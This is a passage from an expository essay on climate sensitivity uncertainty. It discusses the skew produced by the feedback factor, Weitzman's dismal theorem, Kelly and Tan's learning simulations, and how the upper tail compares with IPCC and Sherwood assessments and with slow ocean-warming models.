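The objection is algebraically correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of a. *another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), a blog post on Zaliapin and Ghil's paper, called the argument elegant but noted that sensitivity can still be high if the nonlinearity is small. The paper's examples used values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for a, which give warming of 6.3°C, 2.0°C and 0.6°C at f = 1. Roe and Baker (2011), in their *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, collected twelve results from published climate models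 and found values between about −0.06 and 0.06. A value of 0.06 gives 8.2°C at f = 1, which would rule out the absurdly high temperatures but easily allow 4.5–8°C. Four of the twelve values were negative, which means that the feedbacks grow stronger as the planet warms and the distribution becomes more skewed.

In their *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) accepted that the original paper had applied a linear relationship with an uncertain slope, which removed their main concern. They maintained that the result depended on its two main assumptions, a constant f and a broad, symmetric distribution of errors in f. A narrow distribution, or one with a long tail towards low values, would not produce the same skew. Roe and his colleagues defend a normal distribution for f partly by arguing that sums of many independent quantities tend to be normal. The model figures above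 give this argument only limited support, because cloud feedback alone accounts for most of the variance.

Later work suggests that nonlinearity may make the danger worse. Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot (2015), in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*, agree that the linear equation breaks down in the long tail. But if feedbacks strengthen with warming, the planet becomes more sensitive as it warms, which causes further warming. With some feedback values within the range of existing climate models, their equation has no nearby equilibrium after one or two doublings of carbon dioxide. How far the planet would then warm depends on terms that the equation omits and nobody has measured well. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence*, found that the warming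 from each doubling rose with the level of carbon dioxide in 13 of 14 climate models.

Recent observations are unlikely to show whether the overall feedback is changing. *Statistical noise and missing forcing limit estimates of Earth's feedback* (Gyuleva, Knutti and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard method that estimates the feedback over successive 30-year windows. In their climate model, the method could not distinguish trends shorter than about a century from statistical noise.

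### What it would take to remove the skew

In *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, Roe and Armour (2011) answer both sets of critics by asking how far the assumptions would have to change before the distribution became symmetric. They measure skew by dividing the distance between the median and the 95th percentile by the distance between the 5th percentile and the median. With a mean f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the 5th percentile is 2.1°C, the median is 3.4°C and the 95th percentile is 8.6°C, which gives a ratio of 4. A symmetric distribution would have a ratio of 1.

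Reducing the uncertainty in f alone would remove the skew only if the standard deviation of f fell by a factor of about 10,000. Nonlinear feedbacks would remove it only if a were about 1.2, which is about twenty times the largest value that Roe and Armour consider realistic. Much smaller changes would reduce the skew. A standard deviation of 0.07 would lower the ratio to 2. The largest realistic nonlinearity would lower it to 2.8, so their statement that nonlinearity has very little effect on the asymmetry seems too strong.

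Roe and Armour also show that the skew appears in estimates that do not use climate models' feedbacks. One can estimate climate sensitivity by dividing the warming so far by the net heating that caused it, then multiplying by the heating from doubled carbon dioxide (3.7 watts per square metre). They put the warming at 0.76°C and the net heating, after subtracting the heat that the oceans take up, at 0.90 watts per square metre with a standard deviation of 0.55. The central estimate is then about 3.1°C. If the net heating were one standard deviation higher, the sensitivity would be 1.9°C, but if it were one standard deviation lower, the sensitivity would be 8.0°C. The skew arises because the uncertain quantity is again in the denominator. This is good evidence against Hannart and colleagues' suggestion that the result has no connection with climate, though it does not show that the range cannot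 shrink.

Roe and Armour concede that the range narrows however one measures it, but they say the chance of more than 4.5°C remains "stubbornly persistent". One reason is that the most likely value rises as the uncertainty falls. In the example, it rises from 2.8°C to 3.2°C when the standard deviation falls from 0.13 to 0.065. The median stays at 3.4°C, so half of the probability always lies above that temperature.

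The amplification of errors and the skew therefore still hold despite the criticism, at least for realistic uncertainty about f, but the claim that better knowledge of feedbacks would leave the range of warming almost unchanged does not. The chance of 4.5–8°C stays near a fifth as the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10, then drops to a tenth at 0.065. The far end of the tail is the least reliable part of the calculation because it depends on how feedbacks behave near f = 1. Warming that high would also take a very long time to arrive.

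### When harm rises steeply

The same problem can arise with infectious disease. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one case will produce an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total. If R is between 0.45 and 0.55, the expected total is about two cases. An equally narrow range for R, from 0.85 to 0.95, gives expected totals from about 7 to 20.

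How much a small error in a measured quantity changes the estimated harm depends on the slope of the relationship between them. Where harm rises steeply, it can be much less certain than the measured quantity, and several steep relationships in a row make this worse. If the feedback factor f is 0.78 rather than the expected 0.65, it is 20% higher, but warming is 59% higher, and damage is about 150% higher if it grows with the square of warming. A government that wants to know whether research has made it safer should therefore look at the remaining chance of intolerable damage, because the error bar on f can shrink a good deal before that chance becomes acceptable.

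## How quickly the worst values can be ruled out

Economists disagree about how quickly evidence can lower the estimated probability of intolerable warming. Some argue that learning about extreme outcomes must be slow because such outcomes are rare. But in Kelly and Tan's model, a planner who takes about eighty years to learn the exact climate sensitivity rejects very high values in about fifteen. The two views concern different unknowns, so they are easier to reconcile than they seem.

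### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) made the best-known case for slow learning in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. People learn mostly about the middle of a distribution from past observations. These include too few disasters to establish how often disasters happen, so beliefs about the far tail depend heavily on the prior.

He turned this into a theorem about future consumption. In its simplest version, people know the average growth of consumption but not its spread, which they estimate from a limited number of observations. If they knew the spread, growth would have a thin-tailed normal distribution. Because they don't, they must average over many possible spreads, some large, and the resulting distribution has a fat tail. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size. More observations raise that power, but no finite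 number makes the tail thin.

The harm grows faster than the probability falls. Suppose a disaster's size is the number of times it halves consumption, and each halving doubles the value of an extra unit of consumption. That unit is then 1,024 times as valuable after a disaster of size 20 as after one of size 10. If probability falls with the fourth power of size, the larger disaster is only 16 times less likely, so it adds more to the expected value. Still larger disasters add even more, and the total is infinite. Better evidence might raise the power from 4 to 50. A disaster of size 20 would then add less than one of size 10, but one of size 200 would still add more than one of size 100.

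Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. People who face such a tail would give up an unlimited amount of consumption today for one more unit in the future, no matter how much evidence they had gathered.

Weitzman thought some conceivable disasters deserve more alarm than others. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to rule out all but a very small probability of a large asteroid impact. Weitzman put the chance of more than 20°C of warming within about two centuries at 1%, roughly 10,000 times his figure for such an impact, though he called his climate figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

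### What a cap changes

A disaster of size 10 would leave people with less than a thousandth of today's consumption, which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption, below which people die. The floor depends on how much society would pay to avoid a small chance of its own destruction. This value, V, is measured in multiples of present consumption. If V is 100, lowering the chance of destruction by 0.01 percentage points is worth about 1% of consumption. Studies find a V of roughly 100 for individuals and their own lives, and Weitzman presumes that it is much higher for a whole civilisation.

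With his assumptions about risk aversion, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability p of destruction is:

share = pV / (1 + pV)

In Weitzman's example, the probability is 0.5%, V is 1,000, and the share is 83%. With the same probability, the share would be 33% if V were 100 and 98% if V were 10,000.

Other economists objected to the infinite result. Kelly and Tan report that Costello, Neubert and colleagues (2010) showed that the theorem fails if possible warming has an upper limit, and argued that it should have one because infinite temperatures are physically impossible. Nordhaus (2010) said the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion.

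Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He accepted that a cap removes the infinity, but said it leaves a large finite number that depends on where the cap is set. A limit on warming doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how much harm very high temperatures would do. The formula supports his point, since its answer ranges from a third of consumption to nearly all of it depending on V, and there is little evidence about V.

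But a cap does make learning useful, because the amount worth paying then depends on how much probability remains in the tail, rather than staying infinite after any finite number of observations. If V is 1,000, the share worth paying falls from 83% to 9% when the chance of destruction falls from 0.5% to 0.01%. Similarly, in Kelly and Tan's model, the tail of climate sensitivity stays fat forever, but evidence can make the probability in it arbitrarily small.

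They cap climate sensitivity at 26.8°C, partly because their numerical method needs a limit. For the harm from warming, they use a formula of Weitzman's:

share of output lost = 1 − exp(−0.003·T²)

Warming of 3°C reduces output by 2.7%, 10°C by 26%, and 26.8°C by 88%. The planner knows the formula for these losses from the start, so it only has to learn how strongly the planet warms.

### Learning times in the simulations

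Kelly and Tan chose 50 possible true values for climate sensitivity and ran their model 150 times for each, with different random weather each time. In every run, they recorded the year in which the planner permanently rejected the tail. They then averaged these years across runs, giving more weight to the true values that the planner's prior made more probable.

The tail begins 1.5°C above the planner's current estimate, so it moves as the estimate changes. Kelly and Tan preferred this to a fixed boundary because the tail would be hard to reject if the true value lay just below the boundary. If the boundary were 5°C and the true value 4.9°C, the planner would have to learn the true value almost exactly to reject the tail.

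| Test | Average years, one-equation climate | Average years, with an ocean layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tail learning, 99% confidence | 9 | 16 |
| Tail learning, 99.9% confidence | 15 | 24 |
| Full learning | 85 | 111 |

These figures come from the results table of the 2013 draft, which is not fully consistent. Its introduction gives 17 years for tail learning at 99.9% confidence, and its text gives 80 years for full learning. The table's caption also defines the tail as starting 1.5°C above the true value, not above the current estimate. The abstract of Kelly and Tan's published 2015 version repeats that overall learning is slow and that the tail shrinks quickly, but gives no number of years. The difference between 15 and 17 years is therefore not worth much attention, but tail learning is much faster than full learning on any of these figures.

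A planner that stopped at the first rejection would finish sooner, after 7 years at 99% confidence or 10 years at 99.9%. Some of these rejections would be premature, because a later run of hot years can make the high values plausible again.

Adding an ocean layer lengthens the time needed to reject the tail by about two thirds to three quarters, though Kelly and Tan call the increase slight. The likely reason for the increase is that the planet in the one-equation model warms very fast. With Kelly and Tan's starting values, its temperature rises from 0.73°C to about 1.0°C within two years, and a warmer planet makes each year's reading more precise. An ocean that absorbs heat delays this warming. Kelly and Tan are right, though, that the planner still rejects the tail decades before learning the exact value.

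### Why the tail goes first

The planner can rule out the highest values of climate sensitivity without seeing a disaster. A planet with a sensitivity of 7°C would differ every year from one with a moderate sensitivity, so even an ordinary year is evidence against a sensitivity that high.

Likelihood ratios measure how strong this evidence is. The table compares three higher sensitivities with 2.76°C. The calculations use the temperature of 0.8°C and the weather noise from the earlier ten-year illustration, and assume that this year's temperature is exactly what a sensitivity of 2.76°C predicts.

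| Higher value | Likelihood ratio after one such year | After ten such years |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 4.26°C | 0.67 | 0.018 |
| 7°C | 0.30 | 0.000007 |

Ten ordinary years barely lower the odds of 3°C, but they reduce the odds of 4.26°C by a factor of more than fifty and practically rule out 7°C. The evidence for one value over another grows with the square of the difference between their predicted temperatures, so the planner rejects distant values long before it can separate close ones.

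The tail also starts with little probability. In the same illustration, a sensitivity of 4.26°C corresponds to a b1 (the yearly carry-over of warming) of 0.77, and about 17% of the prior lies above it. If the estimate stays at its starting value of 0.65 while the updating formula shrinks the standard deviation, the probability above 4.26°C falls to 1.3% after five years and 0.14% after ten. The planner passes the 99% test in the sixth year and the 99.9% test in the eleventh, although full learning at the same temperature would take around 180 years.

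Kelly and Tan's simulations for this true value show the same pattern. The tail's probability falls from 16.5% to 1.3% after five years and 0.02% after ten. The last figure is lower than in the illustration because the planet warms in their simulations. After ten years, the planner's 95% range for climate sensitivity still runs from 2.39°C to 3.30°C.

Tail learning is fast partly because, as Kelly and Tan note, the standard deviation of the weather is small, at 0.11°C. With the larger variance of 0.042 that Jensen and Traeger estimated, passing the 99% test in the illustration would take about 21 years, and passing the 99.9% test about 38. This is still much faster than full learning.

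### What ordinary years do not reveal

This argument works because the same parameter determines both the temperature in an ordinary year and the warming in an extreme future. Weitzman's argument still applies when ordinary and extreme outcomes don't depend on the same parameter.

Weitzman's theorem concerns consumption after climate damage, and today's temperatures contain almost no information about how an economy would cope with 10°C of warming. A planner could therefore learn that 10°C is very improbable and still be unsure whether it would cost a quarter of output or nearly all of it. Kelly and Tan leave out this uncertainty about damage by giving the planner a damage formula. They varied the planner's patience to check their results, but did not vary the damage formula or the cap on warming.

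The temperature record may also do little to rule out feedbacks that begin only on a warmer planet. This would be true of carbon dioxide and methane that thawing soils might release, if most of the thawing is still to come. Weitzman averaged 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity and read them as giving a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then added the warming from these soil releases, which raises the feedback factor f by about 0.067 according to one study of ice cores. Because f was already high in these cases, this small addition moved the 5% threshold to 11.5°C and the 1% threshold to 22.6°C.

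Kelly and Tan acknowledge this problem, but reply that the planner can sometimes study the mechanism before it becomes important. For example, scientists can use the ice that has melted so far to estimate how much melting ice adds to warming. That is a reasonable answer for ice, but it only works if someone has identified the mechanism and is measuring it.

### When the truth is bad

Learning time differs greatly between benign and dangerous planets, which the average doesn't show. The next table gives Kelly and Tan's results for three true values. The last column is the number of years until the planner's emissions are within about 1% of those it would choose if it knew the true value.

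| True sensitivity | Tail learning, 99.9% confidence | Full learning | Emissions close to the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 5 years | 57 years | 4 years |
| 2.76°C | 7 years | 64 years | 16 years |
| 5°C | 16 years | 106 years | 17 years |

Learning takes even longer when the true sensitivity is higher. If the tail begins at 10°C, which corresponds to a true sensitivity of about 8.5°C, the planner needs almost fifty years. For the highest values Kelly and Tan tried, the planner needs ninety years or more.

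One reason is that the planner starts from a moderate estimate and needs enough evidence to abandon it. Another is that high sensitivities are hard to tell apart. Planets with sensitivities of 2.76°C and 4.26°C differ by 0.12 in b1, but planets with 5°C and 6.5°C differ by only about 0.045. A high-sensitivity planet warms more, which makes the readings more precise, but not enough to make up for the smaller difference in b1.

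In the ten-year illustration, if the true sensitivity is 5°C, the planner's estimate rises on average from 2.76°C to about 4.6°C. The tail then begins at about 6.1°C and still holds 11% of the probability, compared with 0.14% when the true sensitivity is moderate.

Kelly and Tan correctly observe that these slow cases hardly raise the average, because the prior makes them improbable. But the prior still puts about a one-in-six chance on a sensitivity above 4.26°C, and those are the cases in which a government most needs the answer early.

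The moving boundary also makes "rejected" sound more comforting than it is. On a planet where the true value is 5°C, a planner passes the test after 16 years by ruling out values above about 6.5°C, but by then it has also learned that the planet is much more dangerous than it had thought.

### What the planner does in the meantime

Kelly and Tan compare three planners. The first knows the true sensitivity, the second is uncertain but expects to learn, and the third is equally uncertain and knows that it will never update its beliefs. The two uncertain planners emit less than the informed one in case the sensitivity is high. The table shows how much less they emit when the true value is 2.76°C.

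| Emissions below those of the informed planner | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that learns | 19% | 8% | 4% | 1% | −0.5% |
| Planner that never learns | 38% | 46% | 48% | 48% | 46% |

The planner that learns relaxes its extra emissions cuts as the worst values become less likely. By 2050 it emits slightly more than the informed planner, because it cut emissions more than necessary in the early years and can now emit more. The planner that doesn't learn keeps guarding against values that thirty or forty years of data would have ruled out.

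The carbon tax follows the same order, starting at about $37 a ton for the informed planner, $46 for the planner who learns and $60 for the one who never learns. Uncertainty therefore adds $22.94 a ton to the initial tax without learning, but only $8.84 with learning.

Kelly and Tan conclude that the tail drives early policy and that the remaining uncertainty hardly matters once the planner has rejected the tail. The timing roughly supports them. When the true value is 2.76°C, the planner rejects the tail after 7 years, but emissions are still almost 5% below the informed level a year later and come within about 1% of it only after 16 years.

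The value of learning also depends on how much the planner cares about the future. When Kelly and Tan lower the planner's discount rate on future welfare from 5% to 3% a year, initial emissions are 47% below the informed level without learning and 36% below it with learning. Learning then removes a quarter of the insurance, compared with half in the main case. A more patient planner wants large cuts across a wide range of possible sensitivities, so finding out which one is true changes its choice less.

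If the true sensitivity is 5°C, the informed planner cuts emissions by 52% at once. The learning planner does not know the true sensitivity, so it starts with the same 19% cut it would make at any other value. It corrects most of the error within 17 years, then emits slightly less than the informed planner for decades to bring the stock of greenhouse gases back to the optimal level.

This correction is easy partly because of how Kelly and Tan built the model. It has no tipping points, and they accept that irreversible changes would call for more caution and make learning less of a substitute for early emissions cuts. Its temperature also responds quickly, closing 35% of the gap to its final level each year when b1 is 0.65, whereas Weitzman stresses that the real climate takes centuries to respond fully. A government that discovers the danger late may already have committed the planet to much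 of the warming.

Kelly and Tan describe a 2011 exchange in which Weitzman argued that the climate's inertia makes learning less relevant to near-term policy, and Nordhaus replied that severe climate change should be evident within fifty years, which would leave time to act. Kelly and Tan's simulations favour Nordhaus, but their model responds within a few years, so it is a weak test of Weitzman's objection.

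### Two opposite effects on the carbon price

The risk premium is the part of the carbon price due to uncertainty. Jensen and Traeger found in *Structure, Shocks, and Speed* that learning lowers this premium by narrowing the planner's belief but raises it by moving the best estimate.

A simplified example, not theirs, shows why. Suppose harm equals the square of climate sensitivity, and the planner's estimate is 3°C with a variance of 1. Expected harm is then 3² + 1, or 10. If the planner were certain of 3°C, harm would be 9, so the premium is 1. Now suppose research will move the estimate to 2.2°C or 3.8°C, with equal probability, and leave a variance of 0.36. Expected harm will then be 5.2 or 14.8, which still average 10.

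Harm rises more steeply at higher sensitivities, so moving the estimate up to 3.8°C adds more harm than moving it down to 2.2°C removes. In this example, that exactly offsets the gain from reducing the variance to 0.36, though the two effects need not cancel in a full climate model. A modeller who reduced the variance but kept the estimate at 3°C would get 9.36 and wrongly conclude that learning had removed almost two thirds of the premium.

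Knowing the answer therefore reduces expected harm only if someone acts on it. In the example, the planner benefits by cutting emissions more if the estimate rises to 3.8°C and less if it falls to 2.2°C. Jensen and Traeger (2021), in *Pricing Climate Risk*, derive a general formula for the premium and find that it is lower when future policymakers can respond. The largest part of the premium arises because output losses steepen as temperature rises.

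The premium is similar in two different models. In their 2013 draft, Jensen and Traeger found that uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises the best carbon tax today by about 25%. Kelly and Tan's figures imply a 24% increase with learning. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since the models use different noise and assumptions about the tail.

### Smaller cuts and postponed cuts

In the work of Hwang and colleagues, a planner who learns also cuts emissions less than one who does not. They report in their 2017 paper that the more the tail affects policy, the more learning offsets that effect, because evidence can remove more unnecessary caution. Learning also makes their planner's carbon tax depend less on the true climate sensitivity.

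In *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed uncertainty*, an earlier version of this work, Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2014) describe learning as relatively slow and say that it resolves the uncertainty only partly. Learning still weakened the case for strict emissions cuts, and the planner had fewer regrets when the true value differed from its first guess. So the prospect of learning can affect what a planner does now even when learning is slow.

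These results do not contradict the consensus against waiting that Brian O'Neill and sixteen colleagues reported in their 2006 overview, *Learning and climate change*, because making smaller cuts is different from postponing them. Kelly and Tan's planner that learns charges a carbon tax of $46 a ton, compared with $60 for the planner that never learns and $37 for the planner that already knows the sensitivity is moderate. Postponement would mean charging nothing until the evidence arrived, and none of the three planners does that. Even the planner that knows the sensitivity is moderate has a reason to tax emissions, because moderate warming also does damage.

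The overview predates these studies of fat tails and learning, so its consensus does not reflect them. The studies suggest that a government can start with smaller cuts if it expects good evidence soon and is ready to change course, but they do not overturn the consensus. The planner in these models always changes course. On a planet with a sensitivity of 5°C, it raises its cut from 19% to more than half within two decades. A government that could not tighten its policy so sharply would gain less from learning, and its best starting tax would be closer to the $60 set by the planner that never learns.

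## Predicted and actual learning about climate sensitivity

Kelly and Tan's planner starts learning in 2005, so we can now compare its progress with more than twenty years of real temperatures and research. If the true climate sensitivity is moderate, the planner has practically ruled out values above 4.26°C by 2015. Climate scientists had not ruled them out by then, or by the major assessments of 2020 and 2021.

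### The assessed range since 1979

In 1979, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, a review of climate model predictions by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would most probably warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same range of 1.5–4.5°C in its fifth report in 2013, but added that the true value had a better than 66% chance of lying inside it. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*, complained that the range had not narrowed in over thirty-five years.

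The estimated range of climate sensitivity narrowed in 2020, when Sherwood, Webb and colleagues published *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. The paper used Bayes' rule to combine evidence from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. In 2021, the IPCC's sixth report gave a best estimate of 3°C and a narrower range than before.

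| Assessment | Range with roughly a two-in-three chance | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C (no probability attached) | – |
| IPCC fifth report, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | – |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| IPCC sixth report, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |

Sherwood and colleagues measured a slightly different quantity from the others, the warming implied by the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. This quantity leaves out most of the effect of very slow changes such as melting ice sheets.

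Sherwood and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the lower end of the range. A sensitivity below 2°C is now hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence. The upper end is less secure. When they varied their assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C, but the top of the 5–95% range rose as high as 5.7°C.

The central estimate of climate sensitivity has hardly changed. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, combine observed fluctuations in global temperature with climate models' responses to carbon dioxide and estimate a sensitivity of 3.00°C. This is almost exactly what Charney's group estimated 47 years earlier, though it comes from a single preprint about one method, not a review of all the evidence.

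### The planner's prediction against the assessments

If the true sensitivity is 2.76°C, the planner's probability for values above 4.26°C falls to 0.02% by 2015 and below one in a million by 2020. By contrast, Sherwood and colleagues' ranges for 2020 leave about 17% of the probability above 3.9°C and 5% above 4.7°C, which puts about 10% above 4.26°C by rough interpolation. The IPCC's range a year later leaves 5% above 5°C. Neither assessment could reject 4.26°C with 95% confidence, let alone the 99.9% that Kelly and Tan's test requires.

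In the ten-year illustration used earlier, a single year of temperatures cuts the tail from 17% to just under 10%. On that scale, all the observation and research between 2005 and 2020 achieved about as much as one year in the simple model. (The comparison is loose, because the planner's starting belief came from a survey of climate models and not from a full assessment of the evidence.)

Kelly and Tan did not offer their simulations as a forecast of IPCC reports, and the true sensitivity may be higher than 2.76°C, in which case the planner would need longer. Averaged over all the values in its prior, the planner with an ocean layer needs 24 years to reach 99.9% confidence, which would be 2029. But the same planner reaches 99% after 16 years on average, and real assessors were far from that in 2021. A high true value should also have raised the central estimate, as it does in the simulations,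 but the real estimate has stayed near 3°C. The likelier explanation for the slower real learning is that real temperatures contain less information about sensitivity than the model assumes.

Caution may explain part of the gap. Assessors allow for errors they cannot quantify, and Sherwood and colleagues advise readers to treat their 5–95% ranges with more caution than their 66% range. But assessors had far more evidence than the planner, which receives only one global temperature a year.

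Kelly and Tan were right about the most extreme values. In 2009, Weitzman averaged 22 published estimates and found a 5% chance that climate sensitivity was above 7°C. By 2020, the threshold with a 5% chance of being exceeded was 4.7°C, or 5.7°C on the least favourable assumptions. The 2009 and 2020 figures come from different methods, but very high values have clearly become less likely, while values just above 4°C have remained plausible.

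However, the strongest evidence against high climate sensitivity came from the last ice age, because a very sensitive planet would have cooled more than the Earth did. Research of this kind has so far been more informative about the upper tail than yearly temperatures have, despite Kelly and Tan's emphasis on temperature data.

### What the one-equation climate leaves out

The temperature record has been much better at excluding low sensitivities than high ones, and in 2021 the IPCC took only a lower limit from it. Uncertain aerosol cooling, the deep ocean and the uneven pattern of warming help explain this difference, and Kelly and Tan's main model includes none of them.

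Aerosols are fine particles, many of them from burning coal and oil, that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. They have hidden some of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knows exactly how much. If they have hidden a lot, then little net heating has caused the warming so far, and the planet must be very sensitive. The IPCC estimated the net heating from human activity in 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre, with a range from 1.96 to 3.48. In Kelly and Tan's model, the planner knows the heating exactly, so only feedbacks and the weather can explain a difference between the actual temperature and the planner's forecast.

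For centuries, the deep ocean takes up heat that would otherwise warm the surface, so a planet with high climate sensitivity can look much like one with moderate sensitivity for decades. Even in Kelly and Tan's version with an ocean layer, the planner knows how fast heat moves into the water. Real scientists have to estimate this rate too, and may mistake high sensitivity combined with fast ocean heat uptake for lower sensitivity.

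The pattern of warming matters because clouds respond differently depending on which parts of the ocean warm first. Suppose that, with the pattern seen so far, the planet loses an extra 1.7 watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, so the temperature would level off after about 2.4°C of warming. If the slower regions later catch up and the planet then loses only 1.2 watts per degree, the temperature would level off after 3.3°C. The same 0.5-watt correction raises an estimate of 3.1°C to 5.0°C, so uncertainty about the correction widens the upper end of the range most. Sherwood and colleagues report that, in climate models, twentieth-century warming could have been fairly weak even if sensitivity is high.

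### Learning times with a slower ocean

Models that include more of these difficulties give longer learning times. In *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, Urban and colleagues (2014) ran a perfect-model experiment, in which the learner uses the same model that generated its observations, as in Kelly and Tan's simulations. The learner observes global temperature and ocean heat, and by 2030 it can distinguish a sensitivity of 1.5°C from one of 3°C. It takes until 2040 to distinguish 3°C from 4.5°C, and until 2065 to distinguish 4.5°C from 6°C.

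The middle date is the most comparable to Kelly and Tan's, and it is about 25 years later. The high values again take longest to separate, this time because a more sensitive planet takes longer to respond. Urban and colleagues call their learning times optimistic because they assume measurements of heat throughout the ocean, and pessimistic because they use only simple global averages. The pessimism seems to have mattered at the low end, where assessors had largely ruled out 1.5°C by 2020, ten years before the model's date, with the help of evidence the model did not include.

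In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) treat many more quantities as unknown. Their model has a surface layer, which includes the upper ocean, and a deep ocean beneath it. They choose a true sensitivity, run the model forward from 2020 under a middling emissions scenario, and add random variability that persists from one year to the next. They use the resulting surface temperatures and ocean heat as artificial observations.

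The learner starts with 500 guesses drawn from the prior. Each guess is a set of values for the feedbacks, the heating from carbon dioxide, the cooling from aerosols and the properties of the ocean. A computer adjusts each guess to fit the observations without moving it too far from its starting values. The distribution of the adjusted guesses approximates the posterior.

Bauer and colleagues track two measures of sensitivity, the equilibrium climate sensitivity and the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about seventy years. When the true values are 3°C and 1.6°C, observations up to 2050 shrink the 5–95% range for equilibrium sensitivity by 42% and the range for the transient response by 65%. The width of the range for warming by 2100 shrinks from 1.6°C to about 0.5°C.

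Equilibrium sensitivity is much harder to learn if it is high. If the true value is near 5°C, the central estimate is still off by about 16% in 2100, and the 5–95% range is 2.9°C wide. For low true values, the error in 2100 is about 7% and the range is 1.2°C wide. The transient response shows no such difference, and its central estimate in 2100 is within 1.5% of the truth at every value Bauer and colleagues tried.

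### The fast and slow parts of warming

The reason lies in the timing of the warming. The surface layer adjusts to extra heating within about ten years, while the deep ocean takes about 200. In a simplified form of the model:

transient response ≈ F / (λ + γ)

equilibrium sensitivity = F / λ

F is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. For each degree of warming, λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space and γ is the heat the deep ocean takes up. Over the next few decades, observers will mostly see the combined effect of λ and γ. They can see the effect of λ alone only once the deep ocean has stopped taking up heat.

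On a very sensitive planet, λ is small compared with γ, so changes in λ barely affect the transient response. In Bauer and colleagues' central values, F is about 3.8 and γ is about 1.1 after their correction for how ocean heat uptake alters the planet's energy balance. With these values, raising the equilibrium sensitivity from 2°C to 3°C adds about 0.33°C to the transient response, but raising it from 5°C to 6°C adds only about 0.15°C, which variations in the weather can easily obscure for a long time.

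At high sensitivities, the learner also tends to overestimate both the heating from carbon dioxide and the heat lost to space. These errors largely offset each other in the temperature record, much as Leach's confounded parameters do.

Even these learning times are probably too short. The learner fits the observations with the same model that produced them, so the estimates leave out the time needed to discover that a model is wrong. Bauer and colleagues also hold the feedbacks fixed as the pattern of warming changes, and they expect that letting them vary would slow learning further. They also assume that aerosol pollution will decline, which speeds up learning by exposing more of the warming from carbon dioxide.

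The relevant learning time for a government depends on how far ahead it plans. Policies based on a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before the planet passes a chosen temperature, rely mainly on the transient response, and thirty years of observations could improve them a great deal. A government planning for 2300 would learn much less from the same observations, especially if climate sensitivity is high.

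### Heat that arrives centuries later

The ocean warms slowly, which delays the harm from high climate sensitivity as well as the evidence for it. In *Climate sensitivity: should the fat tail wag the policy dog?* (2013), Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman find that even if sensitivity is very high, the planet would need many centuries to reach the temperatures in the fat tail. They conclude that the tail should have little influence on economic analyses that assume continued growth and large damage only at extreme temperatures, though they describe both assumptions as controversial. Discounting reduces the tail's influence further, since at a rate of 1% a year, a loss 400 years from now counts for about a fiftieth of the same loss today.

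A blog reader took this to mean that a more sensitive planet warms later, which would be absurd. Bauman replied that a planet with a sensitivity of 4°C warms by the first degree sooner than one with a sensitivity of 2°C, but takes longer to warm by the full 4°C than the other takes to warm by 2°C.

A rough calculation with the two-layer formulas shows the same thing. Suppose carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled, and the slow part of the warming builds up over about 200 years. After a century, a planet with a sensitivity of 5°C has warmed by about 3.2°C, and one with a sensitivity of 3°C by about 2.1°C. After two centuries, the figures are 3.9°C and 2.5°C. The more sensitive planet is hotter throughout, even though it is further from its final temperature.

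A government that waits therefore has some protection against 10°C of warming. If it discovered in 2100 that climate sensitivity was very high, it might still have a century or more to lower the concentration of carbon dioxide before the slow part of the warming arrived. It has much less protection against 3–6°C, which Bauman and Roe regard as the more pressing concern. In their projection, the median outcome was 4°C above the preindustrial level.

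The delay does not help the government learn, because the slow warming is the evidence it is waiting for. In 1979, Charney and colleagues thought that the ocean could delay the warming by several decades, so that people might get no clear warning until enough carbon dioxide had accumulated to make an appreciable change inevitable. The foreword to their report therefore cautioned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

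### Evidence that widens the range or misleads

The models above mostly show uncertainty falling. It can also rise before it falls, as Hannart, Ghil and colleagues suggested in their 2013 paper on disconcerting learning. One way this can happen is through the curved relationship between the feedback factor f and warming. Suppose new evidence raises the best estimate of f from 0.65 to 0.75 and lowers its standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.10. The middle half of the distribution for warming then moves from 2.7–4.6°C to 3.8–6.6°C. Scientists know f more precisely, but the range for warming is about 50% wider.

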